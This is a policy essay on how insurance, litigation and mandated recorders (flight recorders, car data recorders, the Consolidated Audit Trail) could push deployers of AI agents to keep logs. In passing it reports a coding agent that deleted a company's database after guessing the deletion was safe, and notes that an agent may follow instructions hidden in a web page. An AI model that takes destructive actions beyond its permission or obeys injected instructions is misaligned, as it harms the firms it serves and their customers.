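American cyber insurers' loss ratios (claims as a percentage of premiums) have returned to pre-pandemic levels. By itself, this is weak evidence that security has improved. If an insurer collects $100 million and pays out $70 million, its loss ratio is 70 per cent. If it doubles its prices and claims stay the same, the ratio falls to 35 per cent without any customer becoming safer.

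Trout reports that premiums have also fallen back, so higher prices are not the whole explanation. But he also says that exclusions and low limits for catastrophic losses, which reduce what insurers pay out, have helped keep the business profitable. And if he is right that the pandemic caused the surge, claims would have declined anyway as firms secured their remote systems. The figures are consistent with MFA having helped, but they don't isolate its effect.

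Opinions differ widely on how much cyber insurers have improved security. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, says they raised security across whole industries, but gives no figures. CSIS says underwriters largely determined what corporate cyber security looked like in practice, but that the market matured without ever building a way to verify customers' controls. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that most insurers still base prices on revenue and industry, and have done little to strengthen their customers' security. They note that a company may have multi-factor authentication but forget to switch it on for some old accounts, which a questionnaire won't reveal.

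There is stronger evidence that insurers changed what firms had to promise than that they reduced the number of successful attacks. The first finding is enough for a forecast about whether insurers will require auditability, but someone who wants insurers to make agents safer would also need evidence of the second.

### Whether insurers make good regulators

Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012), in *Outsourcing Regulation*, argue that private insurers could give people better incentives to behave safely than government does. Insurers already collect data on losses, set conditions, check claims and assess damage, which are much the same tasks as a regulator's. In a shorter version for the Cato Institute, they add that government regulators generally have no informational advantage and are not paid for performance. Insurers also have a motive to reduce risk, and Jotwell's review of the article emphasises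 competition, which is supposed to push them to do so.

Boilers and electrical goods fit this argument well, because insurers developed expertise and wrote standards that others adopted. Nuclear insurers also estimated the frequency of accidents better than a government report did, although they would not have been in the market without government pressure. Cyber insurance before 2020 is a serious problem for the argument, because competition rewarded the insurers who asked the fewest questions.

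Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in 2022 that most of what people call regulation by insurance is only insurers spending money to undo part of the moral hazard that insurance creates. To count as regulation, these efforts would have to make customers safer than they would have been without insurance. Abraham and Schwarcz also point out, as Trout explains, that an insurer that pays to make a customer safer may soon lose that customer to a rival that can charge less because the risk has fallen.

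This describes cyber insurance well, but the older cases show ways around the problem. Property insurers shared the cost of UL, so no single company paid for research that helped its rivals. American Nuclear Insurers has a monopoly on part of its business, and a mutual's savings go back to its members. Still, none of the four cases provides the clean comparison between insured firms and similar uninsured ones that Abraham and Schwarcz's test requires. The best evidence comes from studies of pollution, cited by Trout, which suggest that insurance reduces catastrophic pollution, such as leaks from storage tanks, but sometimes worsens frequent, minor pollution.

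Woods and Moore called cyber insurance "a weak form of governance" and doubted that it would improve while brokers could shop around for lax insurers. They were right about the market they studied. They also suggested that ransomware might force insurers to influence security in a way nobody had yet seen, but warned that similar hopes had often been disappointed. Woods became more hopeful after 2021, but Schwarcz did not. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to repeat the failures of cyber insurers, and they want governments to require incident reports, audits and tests without waiting for the insurance industry.

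Trout tries to reconcile the two sides by asking when insurance works. He finds that the best results come from mutuals and specialists, in concentrated markets, with large customers and potentially catastrophic losses. Boiler and nuclear insurance fit this description, but UL fits less well because general property insurers created it to deal with ordinary fires. Trout works for AIUC, a specialist insurance company, so he has an interest in the conclusion.

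### The bond insurers before 2008

The companies that guaranteed complex securities before the 2008 financial crisis had several of the features Trout recommends, and they failed badly. A guarantor promised investors that it would pay the interest and principal on a bond if the borrower did not. Most guarantors were specialists, there were few of them, and a wave of defaults could ruin them, so they had strong reasons to look closely at what they insured.

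Many of the securities were bundles of subprime mortgages, home loans to people with poor credit. According to *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, the guarantors could not properly assess these securities, and many helped to spread the risk instead of demanding more transparency. An OECD report quoted in the article explains that a guarantee raised a security's credit standing, which made it more attractive to investors around the world. So besides failing to prevent the losses, the insurance helped to sell the products that caused them.

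An insurer with a lot to lose may still not inspect a product if it believes losses are very unlikely or if the product is too complex for it to understand. Both could be true of AI agents. A buyer may also take insurance as evidence that somebody has examined the agent, even if the underwriter read only a questionnaire.

### What the successful cases had in common

Four conditions separate the older successes from cyber insurance before 2020.

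| Case | Could an inspector find the fault? | Did insurers bear much of the loss? | Could customers avoid the check? | Did the findings stay valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boilers | Yes, such as cracks and burned plates | Yes | Yes, by going uninsured | Until wear created new defects |
| Electrical goods | Yes, in a laboratory | Yes, through fire claims | Not easily, as insurers and shops both wanted the mark | As long as the design stayed the same |
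| Nuclear plants | Largely, with specialist engineers | Yes | No | Fairly well, with regular inspections |
| Cyber before 2020 | Partly, but few insurers looked | Only a minority of it | Yes, by changing insurer | Poorly, as attackers and systems kept changing |

An inspector could find some of the important faults in an AI agent, such as the token that PocketOS had left in a file, much as a boiler inspector could find a cracked plate. Trout and colleagues expect underwriters to need a minimum standard for limiting an agent's tools and data to what its task requires. Insurers could make that standard a condition of cover, as cyber insurers did with multi-factor authentication. The model's own behaviour is much harder to inspect, and an inspection could not have reliably predicted that Cursor's agent would guess that a deletion was safe.

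The insurer's share of the loss is usually small or unclear. Specialist AI policies have limits of at most about $50 million. People in the industry told Trout that insurers give disproportionate attention to policies above roughly $100 million, so even the largest AI policies are probably too small to be examined thoroughly. Most small deployers will get a standard form, as small cyber customers did.

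Customers can also avoid the check easily. Many already have silent coverage, and the market is soft, so a broker can take a client elsewhere if an underwriter demands too much. This condition could change fastest. If agents caused a surge of claims like that of 2020 and 2021, insurers might impose conditions on coverage within a year or two. They could instead leave the market, as they did with terrorism after the 11 September 2001 attacks, and the exclusions they have been filing would make that easy.

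Inspection findings about an agent go out of date quickly. Trout and colleagues estimate that the cycle of development, deployment and learning from use takes about eight months for agents, compared with ten years for cars and fifty for nuclear plants. They see this as an advantage, because insurers could learn much sooner which controls work. But an annual inspection may describe an agent that the customer has since replaced.

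A few insurers inspect AI before covering it. According to CSIS, Munich Re conducted its own evaluation of an AI tool for screening mortgages and insures the tool's performance, much as its subsidiary Hartford Steam Boiler did with boilers in 1866. Beazley's underwriters ask structured questions about AI governance as a condition of cover, which looks more like cyber insurance. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers can price narrow performance guarantees like Munich Re's, but doubt that this will extend to the wider risks of AI.

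The precedents also suggest that insurers would demand outside tests and limits on an agent's permissions before they demanded complete traces. Boiler inspections, UL tests and MFA were all meant to prevent losses, not to help anyone reconstruct them afterwards. The Lloyd's underwriter's remark about good logs supports the same conclusion.

Records mattered most where insurers or operators pooled them, as the nuclear institute did. American anaesthetists and their malpractice insurers pooled closed claims to work out which practices were safer. Anaesthesia deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, and many experts partly credit the project. Cyber insurers were slower. Several large ones formed a company to share claims data only in 2021, after the ransomware losses. If insurers of AI agents follow that example, they may want logs from customers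 that have had an incident well before they want them from every applicant.

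## How claims and lawsuits reward or punish keeping records

An insurer that didn't ask about logs when it sold a policy may need them when the customer makes a claim. Suppose PocketOS had held a policy that covered the rental companies' claims against it but excluded losses caused by faults in the underlying AI model. The insurer might then have needed logs to determine whether such a fault caused the losses.

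### From notice to payment

PocketOS would first notify the insurer. Cyber insurers run 24-hour hotlines and keep panels of approved lawyers, forensic firms and public relations consultants, and Trout and colleagues expect AI insurers to do the same. AI insurers would also need engineers who can stop an agent that is still causing damage, by isolating it or rolling the system back to a safe state. Somebody should copy the logs before any rollback, because a rollback can erase them.

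The insurer would then check whether the event was of a kind that triggers cover under the policy. This became the main point of dispute in the UK Biobank data breach, according to *When AI goes off-script* by the law firm Browne Jacobson. For an agent with valid credentials, such as the one at PocketOS, the answer could depend on what the deployer had allowed it to do. *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker*, by the law firm Morgan Lewis, therefore advises policyholders to preserve logs of an agent's instructions, permissions, decisions and human approvals.

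If the event met the trigger, the insurer would investigate the cause, work out the amount and pay or refuse.

### Separating model error from configuration error

To apply the exclusion, the claims adjuster (the insurer's investigator) must decide whether the fault lay in the model or in what Cursor and PocketOS built around it. Trout and colleagues suggest running the agent's prompts again on the model alone. If the model generates the deletion request in, say, 60 out of 100 runs, the model is probably at fault. If it does so in only two, the adjuster would look for a cause elsewhere, such as a system prompt that put too much pressure on the model, inaccurate data used to adapt it, or a misleading document that the agent retrieved.

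The adjuster needs the exact prompts, the system prompt, the retrieved documents and the model version to do any of this. Trout and colleagues call such an exclusion "effectively unenforceable" unless insurers' standards require deployers to log this information. Even a good log may not be enough if the agent followed an instruction hidden in a web page that has since changed. The policy would also have to specify what happens when the model and the configuration both contributed, as they probably did at PocketOS.

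Missing logs can hurt either side, depending on which clause is in dispute. In American and English law, the policyholder generally has to prove that a loss falls within the cover, and the insurer that an exclusion applies. If PocketOS had no logs and could not show that the event met the policy's trigger, it would get nothing. If only the exclusion was in dispute and the insurer could not prove it applied without logs, the insurer would have to pay.

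Under a policy like this, a deployer is therefore better off without logs whenever the model was at fault. An insurer can remove that advantage by making logging a condition of coverage. A firm that promised logs and kept none would then risk losing its cover, as ICS did over multi-factor authentication.

However, Trout and colleagues expect few claims to be large enough to justify such an investigation. They recommend that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim. Insurers will probably settle small claims based on the customer's own account.

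### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot said customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and applied for a partial refund, which the airline refused.

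In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's small claims tribunal, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, mostly agreed with Moffatt. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the company responsible for everything on its website, whether from a fixed page or a chatbot. It awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

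Technical records played almost no part in Moffatt v. Air Canada. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, and an Air Canada employee had admitted in an email that it was misleading. The airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and the tribunal didn't need any to decide the case.

The tribunal did draw one adverse inference, meaning it assumed that a party had withheld evidence because the evidence would not have helped its case. Air Canada could easily have supplied the price of a bereavement fare but didn't, so the tribunal accepted Moffatt's estimate of $380 per flight before taxes and charges. The tribunal did not have to consider a missing log, but another court could reason about one in the same way.

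The decision doesn't bind other courts, though few companies are likely to try the same argument again. It is a weaker guide to disputes over agents, because a chatbot's customer sees the mistake and can save a copy of it. PocketOS's customers saw only that their bookings had disappeared. They would have needed records from PocketOS, Cursor or Railway to prove what happened.

### Missing AI records in recent cases

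Two American rulings from late 2026 show how a gap in AI records can hurt a party, although neither was about damage done by an agent.

In Airbnb v. Tillman, Alan Tillman, who was defending himself against a trademark claim, gave OpenAI's Codex agent access to a folder containing Airbnb's confidential files. According to *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026), a court order required anyone who intended to submit such files to an AI tool to certify certain safeguards first, including that they could delete the files from it. Tillman had not certified any, and argued that he hadn't uploaded the files because they stayed on his own drive. On 2 December the judge ruled that giving the agent access counted as submitting the files. She barred him from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material and ordered him to pay its expenses for arguing the sanctions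 motion.

Tillman had told Airbnb that he could erase his own copies but could not certify what happened in the provider's retention and backup systems. Most deployers would have the same difficulty and would need a written assurance from the provider. The evidence against Tillman came from his own testimony and emails, so the case did not depend on the agent's log.

The other case, Conservation Law Foundation v. Equilon, is about pollution from a fuel terminal in Connecticut. The foundation's expert witness, the historian Naomi Oreskes, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to filter the documents she would read. In November the court upheld an order to disclose the prompts. The court said they were part of the basis for her opinions because they helped determine which documents she read. But nobody had kept a complete record of the prompts, according to Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just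 Became Required Disclosures* (2026). The foundation has until 18 December to comply, and what the court will do if the foundation cannot is not yet clear.

### The European Product Liability Directive

European law is about to make it riskier for companies to withhold records. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. (The date was 9 December until a correction in May 2026.) The Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for damage caused by a defect, even if the manufacturer was not careless.

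Cursor would count as the manufacturer of its coding agent, and Anthropic would probably count as the manufacturer of a component. A deployer that only uses an agent it bought is not liable under these rules, but a firm that develops an agent for its own use counts as a manufacturer.

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But once they have presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal". The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must be able to protect trade secrets. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which, under the European Union's explanatory recitals, may mean creating new documents from the available evidence. The law firm CMS notes that a defendant may therefore have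 to help the claimant's case, and that manufacturers may be tempted to disclose huge amounts of material.

If the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, the court must presume the product is defective unless the defendant proves otherwise. For example, if a household agent permanently deletes a family's photographs and its vendor refuses to produce its trace of the task, the family no longer has to prove the defect. But this presumption does not apply if the vendor never recorded the task, because it has no trace to disclose. On its own, the rule would favour a vendor that keeps no records over one that refuses to disclose them.

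Two other presumptions give vendors further reason to keep records. The court must presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. According to the recitals, this includes a product that lacks a logging function required by law. The court must also presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely but would find it excessively difficult to prove, for instance because the case is technically complex. The claimant does not have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. A vendor without records would find either presumption hard to rebut.

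The Directive compensates only people, not companies, and only for some losses:

| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Damage to a person's property | Yes, unless the person used it only for work |
| Destroyed or corrupted data | Yes, unless used for professional purposes |
| Purely financial loss, invasion of privacy or discrimination | Not by itself |

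Under these rules, PocketOS could not have claimed for its database, the rental companies for their lost bookings, or Moffatt for the fare. Contracts and other laws will still govern most mistakes by AI agents used in business, such as a wrong payment or a leaked client file.

An insurer that has compensated an injured person can also take over that person's claim under the Directive, where national law or the contract allows it, and ask for the same disclosure. Claimants generally have ten years from the product's release to start proceedings, or 25 for some injuries that are slow to appear, so a vendor that deletes its logs after 30 days may have little evidence to defend itself with.

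### Why a firm might keep fewer records

The same trace can help a firm in one lawsuit and hurt it in another. PocketOS could use a trace in a suit against Cursor to show that Cursor's guardrails had not stopped the deletion. But if the rental companies sued PocketOS, they could use the same trace to show where PocketOS had left the token.

Trout and colleagues note that insurers and policyholders who want to limit liability sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers. Firms then suppress the findings of their own investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence. There is evidence of this in cyber insurance, and they see no reason to expect AI to be different.

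In American federal courts, a firm must preserve relevant records once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If records are lost because the firm did not take reasonable steps to keep them, and nobody can restore or replace them, the court can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. If the firm meant to deprive its opponent of the records, the court can presume they were unfavourable to the firm or decide the case against it. These penalties apply only to records that once existed. Until a firm can reasonably expect a lawsuit, it may delete its logs on a routine schedule or never create them, unless another law requires it to keep records.

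The copyright lawsuit that the New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI shows how heavy the burden of keeping records can become. In May 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT outputs that it would otherwise have deleted. In June the district judge refused OpenAI's request for relief, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). He thought it permissible to infer that some users would want to delete conversations because they had been using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. The duty to preserve new outputs ended on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already set aside, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*.

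The publishers also wanted to read the logs. OpenAI proposed a sample of 20 million anonymised conversations, then tried to hand over only those that involved the publishers' works. In January 2026 the court made it produce the whole sample. National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) says that OpenAI's offer backfired. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that the judges thought users' privacy was sufficiently protected because the sample was a small part of tens of billions of logs, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a court order restricted how the publishers could use the logs.

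In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI, alleging that it had deleted conversation logs and concealed for two years that it had tools to search for their content (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). These remain allegations. OpenAI has also faced demands over the logs it kept.

Other users and makers of AI face similar demands. In February 2026 a New York federal court ordered Bradley Heppner, a defendant in a securities fraud case, to hand over notes on his defence that he had drafted with Claude, according to Arshad's *What You Tell Your AI Could End Up In Court* (2026). The AI music company Udio must give Sony a sample of its prompt and output logs by 18 December, and the two companies hired a neutral statistician to help make the sample representative (Bot Mutiny, *Udio Must Give Sony a Sample of Its Prompt Logs*, 2026).

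Courts do limit which AI records a party must produce. In the OpenAI litigation, the judge refused to make the New York Times produce logs of its own AI use. Susskind (2026) explains in *Discoverability of AI Data* that the newspaper would have had to review over 80,000 entries for legally privileged material. The court estimated that the review would take more than 1,300 hours and cost over $1 million, or about $12.50 per entry. It found the logs irrelevant to the central issue and the cost disproportionate.

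### When a rational firm keeps more

Whether detailed logs save a firm money in a lawsuit depends on how likely they are to clear it and on what would happen without them. Suppose a claimant demands $1 million for an agent's mistake, and the firm is liable only if it was at fault. A full log would show whether it was, but reviewing the log for the lawsuit costs $100,000 (about 8,000 entries at the price above). Without a log, the claimant wins 40 per cent of the time.

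Suppose the careful and careless firms from the insurance example are both uninsured. When an agent makes a serious mistake, the careful firm is at fault in 20 per cent of cases and the careless firm in 70 per cent. If a firm has no log and courts draw an adverse inference from that, the claimant's chance of winning rises to 90 per cent.

| Expected cost of one claim | Careful firm | Careless firm |
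|---|---|---|
| With a log, including review | $300,000 | $800,000 |
| Without a log, ordinary burden of proof | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Without a log, adverse inference | $900,000 | $900,000 |

Firms have to decide whether to keep logs before they know of any claim. At the annual risks given earlier, 2 per cent for the careful firm and 10 per cent for the careless one, logs save the careful firm $2,000 a year under the ordinary burden of proof and cost the careless firm $40,000. If keeping the logs costs another $5,000 a year, neither firm will keep them. With the adverse inference, logs save the careful firm $12,000 a year and the careless firm $10,000. Both savings are more than the $5,000 expense, so both firms keep logs.

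If fines alone enforced a duty to keep logs, they would have to be large to have the same effect. The careless firm gains $45,000 a year by keeping no logs, so if a regulator catches one offender in ten each year, the fine has to exceed $450,000. A smaller fine would be enough if the missing log also counted against the firm in court, as it can under the Product Liability Directive when the law requires a product to have a logging function.

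Because the insurer usually pays for the defence and the damages, a fully insured firm has little reason to keep logs for a lawsuit unless its insurer rewards it for doing so. The insurer may want the logs to check the claim, even though they could weaken its defence of the customer in court. Trout and colleagues want governments to adjust liability and discovery rules so that firms gain less by hiding or destroying incident data.

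Firms can also make logs cheaper to use in court. If the careful firm stores a separate trace for each task, it may be able to hand over a few dozen entries about one mistake instead of thousands about everything its agent did. If that cuts the cost of review from $100,000 to $1,000, the logs save the firm almost $4,000 a year under the ordinary burden of proof. Keeping them still costs $5,000, so even a careful firm might need another reason to do it, such as an insurer's discount or a customer's demand.

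## Recorders required by law in aircraft, vehicles and securities trading

A law can make firms keep records when discounts and customers' demands are too weak to do so. Legislators and regulators have required recorders in aircraft, cars and securities trading, usually despite objections about cost and privacy. Deployers of AI agents could raise the same objections.

### Flight recorders

A series of airline crashes in the early 1940s led the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated American airlines, to draft the first rule requiring a recorder for accident investigations (Grossi, 2006, *Aviation Recorder Overview*). The rule took effect in April 1941 (aiREFORM, *This Day in FAA History*), but wartime shortages delayed the device. The Board extended the deadline three times and withdrew the rule in 1944. It issued another in 1947 but withdrew it a year later because there was still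 no suitable recorder.

The third attempt to require flight recorders lasted. Before the Civil Aeronautics Board issued *Flight Recorders* (1957), supporters thought recorders might have been of some value in about 25 per cent of the accidents the Board had studied. Opponents expected them to help in very few, and estimated they would cost the scheduled airlines alone about $9 million over five years. The Board agreed that the cost was too high for the whole fleet. From 15 July 1958, it required recorders only in aircraft that weighed over 12,500 pounds and were certificated to fly above 25,000 feet. A recorder added relatively little to the cost of these expensive aircraft, and airlines had little experience of flying so high. An amendment in 1960 removed the altitude limit.

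The recorder had to register the time, airspeed, altitude, heading and vertical acceleration. Needles scratched most of this onto metal foil that moved about six inches an hour, so an entire accident could take up a tenth of an inch. Investigators read the scratches through a microscope.

Five measurements were often too few for accident investigators, who spent 30 years asking the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for better recorders. Grossi writes that the agency repeatedly cited cost as its main reason for refusing. A 1972 rule required more measurements but left out the Boeing 707, 727 and 737, even newly built ones, because their designs were older. The FAA's *Flight Recorders and Cockpit Voice Recorders* (1987) required digital recorders in these older designs after a review of accident files showed that the foil recorders often failed. Two fatal 737 crashes prompted a 1997 rule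 that made airlines record what the pilots did with the controls and how the control surfaces moved. Airliners built after August 2002 must record 88 measurements.

### Voices in the cockpit

In the 1950s David Warren, an Australian scientist, built a recorder that captured pilots' voices and instrument readings. The Australian pilots' federation objected that it would be a spy in the cockpit. In June 1960, an airliner approaching Mackay in Queensland crashed into the sea, killing all 29 people on board, and investigators could not determine the cause. The judge who led the inquiry recommended flight recorders, and Australia became the first country to make cockpit voice recording compulsory.

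American airlines also resisted cockpit voice recorders. Their trade association argued that recordings could mislead investigators, because a pilot might say the approach lights were not visible, then see them and say nothing. One airline estimated that meeting the proposed deadline would take 31 of its 105 turbine-powered aircraft out of service, and that the lost revenue would be about twice the installation cost. In *Installation of Cockpit Voice Recorders in Large Airplanes* (1964), the FAA accepted that some recordings might mislead but expected most to help. It gave airlines an extra year for turbine-powered aircraft and exempted several older types.

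Several commenters on the proposal wanted the FAA to restrict the recordings to accident investigations. The FAA agreed not to use them to fine anyone or to take action against a pilot's certificate, but said it could not bind the courts. The limit also didn't settle what airlines could do as employers. In May 1968 the pilots' union, the Air Line Pilots Association, petitioned for a ban on using voice recordings to discipline crew, and later asked for the same protection for flight recorder data, according to the FAA.

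The FAA's 1964 rule also required the voice recorder to be as far back in the aircraft as practicable, where crashes usually do less damage. In 13 of 15 severe accidents, the impact had broken the flight recorder open, and in eight there had also been a fire. The voice recorder had to be painted bright orange so that searchers could find it.

A recorder can survive a crash and still be useless if it stopped too early or recorded over the evidence. Both recorders on Swissair flight 111 stopped nearly six minutes before the plane hit the water in 1998, killing 229 people. Voice recorders were originally meant to keep the last 30 minutes of audio, but a newer American rule requires 25 hours. Airways' *U.S. Mandates 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders* cites the FAA's count of more than a dozen accidents and incidents since 2003 in which investigators got the aircraft too late to save useful audio.

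### Crash recorders in ordinary cars

An event data recorder stores a few seconds of data when a car crashes. Carmakers built the first ones into airbag controllers, which already had sensors for detecting a collision. A typical recorder saves the car's speed, throttle and braking for about five seconds before the crash. It also saves whether the driver wore a seat belt, how abruptly the car slowed down and when the airbags opened. It does not record voices or a whole journey.

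The United States has never required event data recorders in ordinary cars. In 2006 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration adopted a rule for carmakers that chose to install them. It specifies what the recorders must store, how accurate they must be and how well they must survive a crash. Carmakers must also make a tool for reading the data commercially available. The agency proposed requiring recorders in 2012, at an estimated $20 for each car that lacked one, but dropped the proposal in 2019 because nearly all new cars already had them. A common format was therefore enough without a requirement to install recorders, but only because the sensors were already in the cars.

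Privacy campaigners worried about who would read the data that cars record. Congress responded with the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, which says the data belongs to the car's owner or lessee. Other people generally need consent or a court order to access it, with exceptions for safety investigations, medical emergencies and research that doesn't identify the owner or lessee.

The European Union made the recorders compulsory for new car models in July 2022 and for all new cars two years later. Drivers cannot switch them off. The recorder must not store anything that identifies the individual car or its owner, and authorities may receive the data only for accident research and analysis. The American approach makes the recorder more useful in disputes over blame, while the European one mainly helps engineers and regulators learn from many crashes.

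These records have settled some disputes. In 2010, American investigators examined recorders from 58 Toyotas whose drivers had reported sudden acceleration. In 35 cases, the recorder showed that the driver had not braked, which suggested that many of these drivers had pressed the wrong pedal.

### The recorder for automated driving

UN Regulation 157 is the nearest legal precedent for a machine that acts on its own. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, brake and accelerate on motorways. The driver may stop watching the road but must be ready to take over. The regulation came into force in January 2021 in countries that apply it, including EU members, and an amendment later raised the systems' speed limit from 60 to 130 kilometres per hour. The United States does not apply UN vehicle regulations. In 2021 its road safety agency ordered companies to report crashes involving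 automated driving, but it did not require a recorder.

An event data recorder could show that a car hit something at 50 kilometres per hour without braking. It would not necessarily show whether a person or the system was driving, which could decide who is liable. Regulation 157 therefore requires a second recorder, the data storage system for automated driving. It makes an entry whenever one of these things happens:

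- the driver switches the system on or off, or overrides it by steering, braking or accelerating
- the system asks the driver to take over, for instance because the motorway is ending, the driver has unfastened the seat belt or a component has failed
- the system reduces or ignores something the driver does with the controls
- the system starts or ends an emergency manoeuvre
- the system begins to bring the car to a safe stop because the driver has not responded
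- the car detects a collision, or the system or the car has a severe failure

Each entry contains the type of event, the reason, if there is one, the date, the time to within a second and the software version. The reason is a category such as "system failure", not an account of how the software reached its decision. The recorder doesn't have to keep camera images either, so an investigator could establish that the system was driving when the vehicle hit a pedestrian, but not why the system failed to detect the pedestrian.

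The data must survive a crash, and the manufacturer must protect it from manipulation. The system may not switch on unless the recorder is working. This last requirement is stricter than the 1957 flight recorder rule, which allowed an aircraft with a broken recorder to continue to the next stop where someone could repair it.

Under Regulation 157, national law governs access to the recorded data. In Germany, a car with automated driving stores its position and the time whenever control passes between the driver and the system. After an accident, the car's keeper must arrange for the data to reach anyone who needs it to bring or defend a claim. Whoever stores the data normally deletes it after six months, but keeps it for three years if the car was in an accident.

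Carmakers had good reason to accept these terms because they couldn't sell the feature in Europe without approval under the regulation. The log also protects them if a driver falsely blames the system.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell by more than 1,000 points and recovered within the hour, according to WatersTechnology's *The Consolidated Audit Trail faces an uncertain fate*. Some shares briefly traded at $1 and others at more than $100,000. *The SEC Must Not Kill The CAT* (Schiffrin, 2025) describes how the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) needed months to reconstruct this "flash crash". Schiffrin works for Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation.

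The records already existed, but brokers and exchanges kept them in separate systems. The SEC said that joining them was slow and prone to error. An investigator at PocketOS would have faced a smaller version of this problem, because the evidence was spread across four companies.

The SEC proposed the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a single database of orders from all American stock and options markets, on 26 May, 20 days after the flash crash. Schiffrin calls the crash the impetus for the CAT, but the proposal came so soon afterwards that the SEC had probably started work before it. The SEC had also used settlements in 1996 and 2000 to impose smaller audit trails on parts of the market. It wanted the CAT to help detect fraud, recover illegal profits and reconstruct unusual events (SEC, 2010).

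The SEC's *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012) adopted Rule 613, which required the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator, to jointly build a database that tracks each order from the moment a broker receives or creates it, through any routing, change or cancellation, to the trade itself. The SEC approved the exchanges' plan in 2016 and let brokers start reporting in five phases from 2020. The system was completed in July 2024, fourteen years after the 2010 crash.

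Cost was an objection from the start. WatersTechnology's *Audit Trail or Snail Trail?* reports an early SEC estimate that the consolidated audit trail would cost the whole industry about $4 billion to build and $2.1 billion a year to run, while a group of technology companies offered to build one for less than $100 million. In 2016 the SEC expected the database to cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The 2025 budget was more than $248 million, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), partly because the plan assumed about 14.6 trillion records a year and the system received 154 trillion in 2024. At that volume, the 2025 budget comes to about $1.60 per million records, not counting what brokers spend on their own reporting.

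The SEC and the exchanges have since cut the consolidated audit trail's 2026 budget to about $156 million. XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail* (2026) reports that the SEC approved further cost-saving measures in March 2026, including shorter data retention.

The privacy objections were fiercer. The original plan would have combined people's trades with their names, addresses, dates of birth and Social Security numbers. Two SEC commissioners compared the CAT to something from a "dystopian surveillance state", and the head of the American Securities Association, a trade group, called it a "honeypot" for hackers. Schiffrin replies that brokers and exchanges already held the data, and quotes a former SEC lawyer who thinks the industry's real objection is that the database makes cases against firms easier to prove. Schiffrin is right that the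 data already existed elsewhere, but a thief would have had to break into many companies to collect it all.

The SEC removed the most sensitive identifiers from the Consolidated Audit Trail in 2020, and the names, addresses and birth years of American investors in 2025. In January 2026 it made these changes permanent and let the exchanges delete old personal data. Regulators can still follow an order through the market, but to learn who placed it they have to ask a broker, who has ten business days to answer. One industry group warned the SEC that a single answer could contain tens of thousands of unencrypted Social Security numbers.

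Only the SEC, the exchanges and FINRA may use the database, and only for regulation. Exchanges can't use other firms' data commercially. Private litigants have no access, so an investor who sues a broker must get the records some other way.

Opponents also went to court. In 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's order on how to pay for the system. A separate lawsuit challenges the SEC's authority to require the system at all.

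On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed repealing Rule 613 and taking over the Consolidated Audit Trail database, with money from Congress (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). Exchanges and brokers would continue to report substantially the same data. SIFMA, the securities industry's main trade association, had already asked the SEC to take control in *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) adds that firms would have to keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time, check them every day and store proof for three years. Comments are due by 25 January 2027, and the SEC's chairman did not expect the transition to be complete until late 2027 (Atkins, 2026, *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*). Rule 613 remains in force for now. After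 16 years of argument, the dispute is mostly about who runs the database and pays for it, and the duty to report seems likely to survive.

### The precedents compared

| | Aircraft | Ordinary cars | Automated driving | Securities trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Airline crashes in the early 1940s | No single accident | Plans to sell cars that drive themselves | The 2010 flash crash, on top of earlier work |
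| Years from first serious accident to duty | About 17 from those crashes to a lasting duty | More than a century in the EU; no duty in the US | None, as the duty preceded the first approvals in Europe | 2 to the rule, 14 to the complete system |
| Cost per unit | No reliable figure per aircraft; $9 million in total over five years, by opponents' estimate | About $20 per car without a recorder | No separate estimate | About $1.60 per million records, for the central database |
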